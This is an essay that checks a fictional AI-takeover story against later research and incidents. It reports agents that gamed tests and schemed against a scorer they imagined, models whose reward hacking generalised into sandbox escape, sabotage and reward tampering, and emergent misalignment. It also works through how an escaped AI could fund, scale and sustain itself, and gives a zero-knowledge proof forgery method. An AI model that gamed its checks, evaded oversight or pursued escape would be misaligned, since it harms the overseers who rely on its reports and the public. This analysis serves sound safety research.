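The Hugging Face agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the attack's busiest hour. Ninety-seven sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

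Training had prepared them for this by rewarding cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded to inputs. Instead, the agent got hold of the program, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating became more frequent over the training runs that led to the incident.

The agents also made Clippy's biggest mistake. They could work out the secret answers to their tasks quite early, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents would have passed if they had submitted the answers. Much of their later scheming, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get round the scorer they imagined.

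To test whether flawed training could produce such behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. It then tested the model in simulated situations, some based on the summer's incidents, in which another model generated the results of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and give advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models did anything as severe.

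This partly answers the reader who doubted the reward maximiser. Reinforcing particular cheats did produce a general drive for high scores, which carried over into new situations. But a drive to pass the task at hand is much narrower than one that leads HQU to gamble on a one-in-100,000 chance of an enormous payoff. Some of OpenAI's agents even gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Several had already concluded that they had almost no chance, so they gave up little. But others still had large budgets left and hesitated, then went ahead when their peers pressed them, which a pure reward maximiser wouldn't do.

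### Taking on a role

Separate experiments support the story's other motive for HQU, becoming what it has read about. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text described AIs behaving badly or well. They then measured how often each model chose the misaligned option when asked what an AI would do. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut it from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

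Yitz's objection holds up well against this. The models came to resemble friendly AIs as readily as hostile ones, without being promised a reward for either. Hiding the story from crawlers would probably achieve little, since one page is a negligible share of a training set and the experiment's large improvement came from adding good examples. But the experiment changed the models' training data by thousands of documents and measured their answers to questions, whereas HQU reads a single page and acts on it that night.

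A model can also pick up a role from its own conduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class, the effect disappeared, because writing the code no longer implied a malicious assistant. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers later traced it partly to a pattern of activity inside the network that was also strong when the model processed text about villainous characters.

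Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic connected this to reward hacking in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on tests unrelated to coding rewards. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

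This is the closest known counterpart to HQU treating its own acts as evidence of what it is, though the change happens through training rather than reasoning about probabilities. HQU also decides it might be a villain before it goes after the reward, whereas MacDiarmid's model first learned to cheat for reward and became more like a villain as a result.

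## What did LessWrong readers doubt, and were they right?

Most readers admired the story, including several who criticized it. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* drew about 120 comments and 408 karma, LessWrong's tally of votes. Ruby, a member of the site's team, curated the post, selecting it for wider attention, and hoped that "all stories even at all vaguely like this one remain fiction".

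LessWrong users also vote each year on which older posts have lasted. Of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, 168 reached the final vote. The story came seventh, though *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists it as number 6 because the list starts from zero. One reviewer acknowledged clear criticisms and still called it "one of the best of its era". Voters rated how good or important they thought a post was, which doesn't show whether they believed it. They placed Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* two places above the story. That post develops a doubt also raised in the comments, that training would produce a reward maximiser.

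### The links

A reader called Jiro described the story's many links as a Gish gallop, which means making so many weak arguments that an opponent has no time to answer them all. Jbash replied that a Gish gallop piles up separate arguments for one conclusion, while the story makes a single argument and supports each step. After one commenter called the accusation plausible, much of the exchange was about what that word means. Rob Bensinger suggested that a critic could make the complaint more useful by opening the first three links and explaining what is wrong with each.

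LGS checked the story's citation of DeepMind's MuZero as a network that learns "implicit tree search", meaning that it looks ahead through possible moves inside its own calculations. MuZero's programmers wrote an explicit search into it, so LGS thought the citation proved nothing. Nostalgebraist answered that training teaches the network to predict what the search would choose, and that it might learn to do some of the searching itself. LGS wanted evidence that it had, and suggested testing whether a network could beat people at Go with the explicit search switched off.

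DeepMind had come close to that in 2017. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, was rated 3,055 Elo, compared with 3,144 for the full AlphaGo program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, and found that it represented good moves two turns ahead. LGS was right about the citation but too sceptical about the ability.

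Gwern first considered printing the story twice, without links and then with them. That discussion led to the reader mode, which hides the links until the reader reaches the end of the page and then shows them all at once. This makes the surprise work better, but readers still have to open a link to check whether it supports the sentence.

### The counterfeit coins

In the story, Clippy gets its first money from a flaw in how a cryptocurrency's zero-knowledge proofs handle floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store approximate decimals. An anonymous commenter who worked with such proofs every day objected that no zero-knowledge system in use had floating-point numbers in it. Such a proof covers a set of equations, called a circuit, about whole numbers roughly 256 bits long. The circuit would have to imitate floating-point arithmetic with those whole numbers, and a proof that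 normally takes a second and fills tens of kilobytes might then take hours and fill megabytes.

The critic admitted this was a small detail, but asked why anyone should trust Gwern on neural networks after such a mistake on cryptography. The critic also suggested more realistic flaws, including one that the currency Monero had in 2017 and a possible weakness in the mathematics behind Zcash.

Gwern replied that he had chosen the floating-point bug deliberately. He argued that cryptocurrency developers make absurd mistakes all the time, citing a well-known coin that used base-three arithmetic, and that one of them would eventually use a floating-point number. He thought a real bug would probably be more embarrassing than the one in the story.

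Four years later, a flaw turned up in Zcash that would have worked just as well for Clippy. Zcash keeps private transactions in shielded pools, where zero-knowledge proofs hide the amounts. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes a bug that let an attacker create unlimited, undetectable coins in the newest pool, Orchard. The bug had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022, two months after Gwern posted the story.

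The cause was a missing constraint. A circuit's equations must determine every hidden number, because whoever makes the proof can choose any number left free. Orchard's circuit didn't fully constrain an elliptic-curve multiplication, so false inputs could pass the check. The security firm BlockSec explains that this broke the protection against double-spending and that several audits had missed the flaw.

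In April 2026, Shielded Labs had hired Taylor Hornby, a security engineer who knew Zcash well, to look for such flaws. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used it, with custom software and prompts, to examine the Orchard circuit, and had found the bug by the next day. With the model's help, Hornby wrote a working exploit, ran it on a private test network and told Zcash's engineers. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reports that the engineers disabled Orchard on 2 June and installed corrected code the following day.

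Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, stresses that nobody can tell whether a thief exploited the flaw before it was fixed. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, since so few people had the skill, but they concede that cryptography alone can't settle the question. They proposed moving all the coins to a new pool through a "turnstile" that counts them. If people try to move more coins out of Orchard than ever entered it, some are counterfeit. One reader of their post pointed out that a quick thief could move the fakes out first, leaving the loss to honest holders who moved later.

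The critic was right that floating point was an unlikely cause, and Gwern was right that an AI might find a way to forge private cryptocurrency without leaving a trace. Gwern's guess was less daring than it looks, because Zcash had already disclosed a counterfeiting flaw in 2019. Clippy also finds the bug alone in the story, whereas in the real case a person chose the target, knew where to look and reported the result.

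Gwern's broader point about careless programming has held up as well. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits to a skipped step in the setup. Both systems used a method called Groth16, in which a proof consists of three values, A, B and C, and the verifier checks one equation:

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(v, γ) · e(C, δ)

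Here e is a function that combines two points on elliptic curves, v encodes the public claim, and the Greek letters are public values fixed during setup. The software gives γ and δ the same placeholder value, and the last step of the setup is supposed to change δ. If nobody runs that step, the last two terms merge into e(v + C, γ). A forger can then set C to −v, which makes the merged term 1, and copy α and β into A and B, so that the equation holds for any claim. Friendly hackers used this flaw to rescue about $1.5 million from a lottery called Foom, and a thief used it to empty a smaller system, Veil, of about $5,000.

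*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports an AI audit that found misplaced floating-point arithmetic in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of experimental cryptography. One part of the library splits a secret signing key among several people by evaluating a polynomial at each person's number, and it calculated the powers in floating point. That format holds only 53 significant bits, so whole numbers above 2^53, about 9 × 10^15, may be rounded. The sixteenth power of 20 is already about 6.6 × 10^20. People could therefore receive key shares that didn't work.

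This bug corrupted keys rather than letting anyone create money, and the affected code was not a zero-knowledge proof. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions from human experts, rated the bug critical, but Cloudflare rated it low. Chaliasos and Pham's team checked each of the seven bugs in their report before submitting it, because the AI's candidates were easy to produce but not very reliable. The audit also found two ways to break proofs in CIRCL that are closer to the kind in the story, though neither involves floating point.

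Cashing out is harder to do in a day. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, so the size of Clippy's haul is realistic. But the thieves needed around ten days to swap most of it for other cryptocurrency, and Clippy would need ordinary money to pay a cloud company. Clippy would also have to sell before anyone noticed and the price dropped. Zcash fell 31% after the Orchard disclosure, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*.

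### How much Clippy could rent or hijack

Clippy spends $50 million an hour that weekend, a rate of $438 billion a year. That is about as much as the whole world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, which Synergy Research Group put at $419 billion.

An Nvidia H100 typically rented for $2 to $3 an hour in late 2025. At $2.50, Clippy's budget would rent 20 million of them. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had the computing power of somewhat more than 15 million H100s. If that stock grew 3.3-fold in 2026, in line with the earlier trend, it would equal about 50 million H100s by the end of the year, and Clippy would need two fifths of it. Owners had already promised most of those chips to other users. Microsoft warned investors in October 2025 that it would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026.

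The story's figures are at least consistent with one another. If HQU used the full legal limit of 4.32 × 10^24 operations in ten hours, it ran 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 300,000 H100s at 40% of their peak. A hundred times that computing power would take 30 million H100s, not far from the number the money would buy.

Keeping Clippy running would cost much less than expanding it. Its weights take up 50 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 625 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those costs about $1,600 an hour. Half a billion dollars would last ten hours at the story's rate of spending, but would keep a single copy running for more than 36 years. An escaped model could easily cover its running costs with a modest theft. But it couldn't buy a hundredfold increase in computing power over a weekend in 2026, because not enough machines are available to rent.

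The botnet looks less plausible. For a billion hijacked devices to reach 10,000 times HQU's computing power, each would have to deliver about 1.2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, more than an H100's peak. A current phone or laptop manages a few per cent of that at best. HQU may have run well below the limit, and the devices of 20XX may be much faster, but both differences would have to be large to close the gap. A billion devices is also far more than any known botnet has had. When American prosecutors broke up the 911 S5 botnet in 2024, the FBI's director called it probably the largest ever. It covered 19 million internet addresses.

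### Scattered machines

The anonymous critic had programmed supercomputers too, and thought it absurd that Clippy could spread over rented machines and come within a factor of 100,000 of its original speed. One of the critic's two reasons for that number was a rule of thumb for how much faster specialised chips are than general ones. Gwern answered that the chips used for neural networks are already specialised, and that if an ordinary Nvidia card were 10,000 times slower than the alternative, nobody would train anything on it.

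The second reason was delay, since a message crosses a supercomputer's internal network in under 100 nanoseconds but takes tens of milliseconds between clouds, at least 100,000 times as long. Gwern thought the slowdown would be far smaller than that, because much of Clippy's work consists of separate trial runs that hardly need to communicate. Volunteers had already trained a strong Go program, Leela Zero, on their own computers, and experiments with small language models suggested a slowdown of about five times. Clippy could also use extra stolen computing power to reduce the need for communication. If all that failed, it could seize a supercomputer, as it does in the story.

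Later research has mostly favoured Gwern. The delay matters in full only if the machines must wait for each other at every step. In November 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps. The groups then average the changes to their weights and start again from the result. With eight groups, this did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The models they tested had at most 400 million parameters, but a year later the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time, which is a slowdown of about 1.2 times, far less than the critic's figure of 100,000.

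In May 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. Scattered contributors generated attempts at problems and sent them back for the model to learn from, much as Gwern had described.

But these projects are small. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a seventieth of the story's legal limit. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading laboratories' runs. The computation used in internet runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading laboratories. If both rates lasted, which is doubtful, the internet runs would catch up in about five years.

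DiLoCo also requires every group to hold the whole model and send an update about as large as the model. For a 50-terabyte model, one exchange would take 46 days over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, or a little over an hour between data centres with a link a thousand times faster. Compression would shorten both times. Clippy could plausibly join rented data centres into one training run, but adding a billion phones and laptops would not help much.

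Those devices would struggle even to run the existing model. With 16 gigabytes of memory each, it would take 3,125 of them to hold one copy. If each calculation had to pass through them in turn, with a 30-millisecond delay per hop, Clippy would produce one token about every minute and a half. In 2022, a volunteer project called Petals showed that this works on a smaller scale by running the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM over the internet at about one token a second. Many calculations can share such a chain, so the total output could still be large, but each calculation would be slow. To fight a war in real time from people's laptops, Clippy would first need to train much smaller versions of itself, which would presumably be less clever.

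### Who keeps the power on?

Several readers accepted the hacking but doubted what came after it. One pointed out that making anything new requires factories, which Clippy doesn't have, and that an AI that stayed hidden could order equipment with its cryptocurrency and wait a month for delivery, while attacking openly gives people a chance to shut everything down. PoignardAzur thought people could switch off the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes, and that power stations would stop soon after their operators died.

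Gwern answered the first point with the war in Ukraine, then two weeks old. Russia had spent about a decade trying to be able to cut itself off from the internet, and Ukraine was flying drones over Starlink, a satellite network that a local power cut would not stop. Running some computers takes much less electricity than running a civilisation and its computers. The International Energy Agency's figures support this, since data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

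PoignardAzur still objected that Russia had not been trying as hard as governments would if humanity were at stake. And supplying even a little electricity takes fuel, repairs and spare parts, which depend on mines, refineries and chip factories. Clippy would have to keep all of these going with only the robots that existed when it struck, and those robots would need power and repairs too. PoignardAzur expected rebuilding from rubble to take years. Another reader guessed that the physical world would delay Clippy by months or years without changing the outcome.

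Real robots have improved a lot since then, but they are nowhere near running an economy. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, most fixed in place and doing one job. Small error rates also add up over a long job. A robot that got each step of a repair right 96% of the time and couldn't recover from a mistake would finish a fifty-step repair only 13% of the time.

The story avoids this problem with nanomachines, but without them the objection is strong. An AI that killed everybody in 2026 would probably stop working soon afterwards, when the fuel ran out or the hardware failed. That gives a clever AI a reason to wait until robots can replace the people it depends on. This is less reassuring if the AI is reckless or misjudges its position, as Clippy does on its first night. PoignardAzur never doubted that Clippy could kill everyone before it stopped working.
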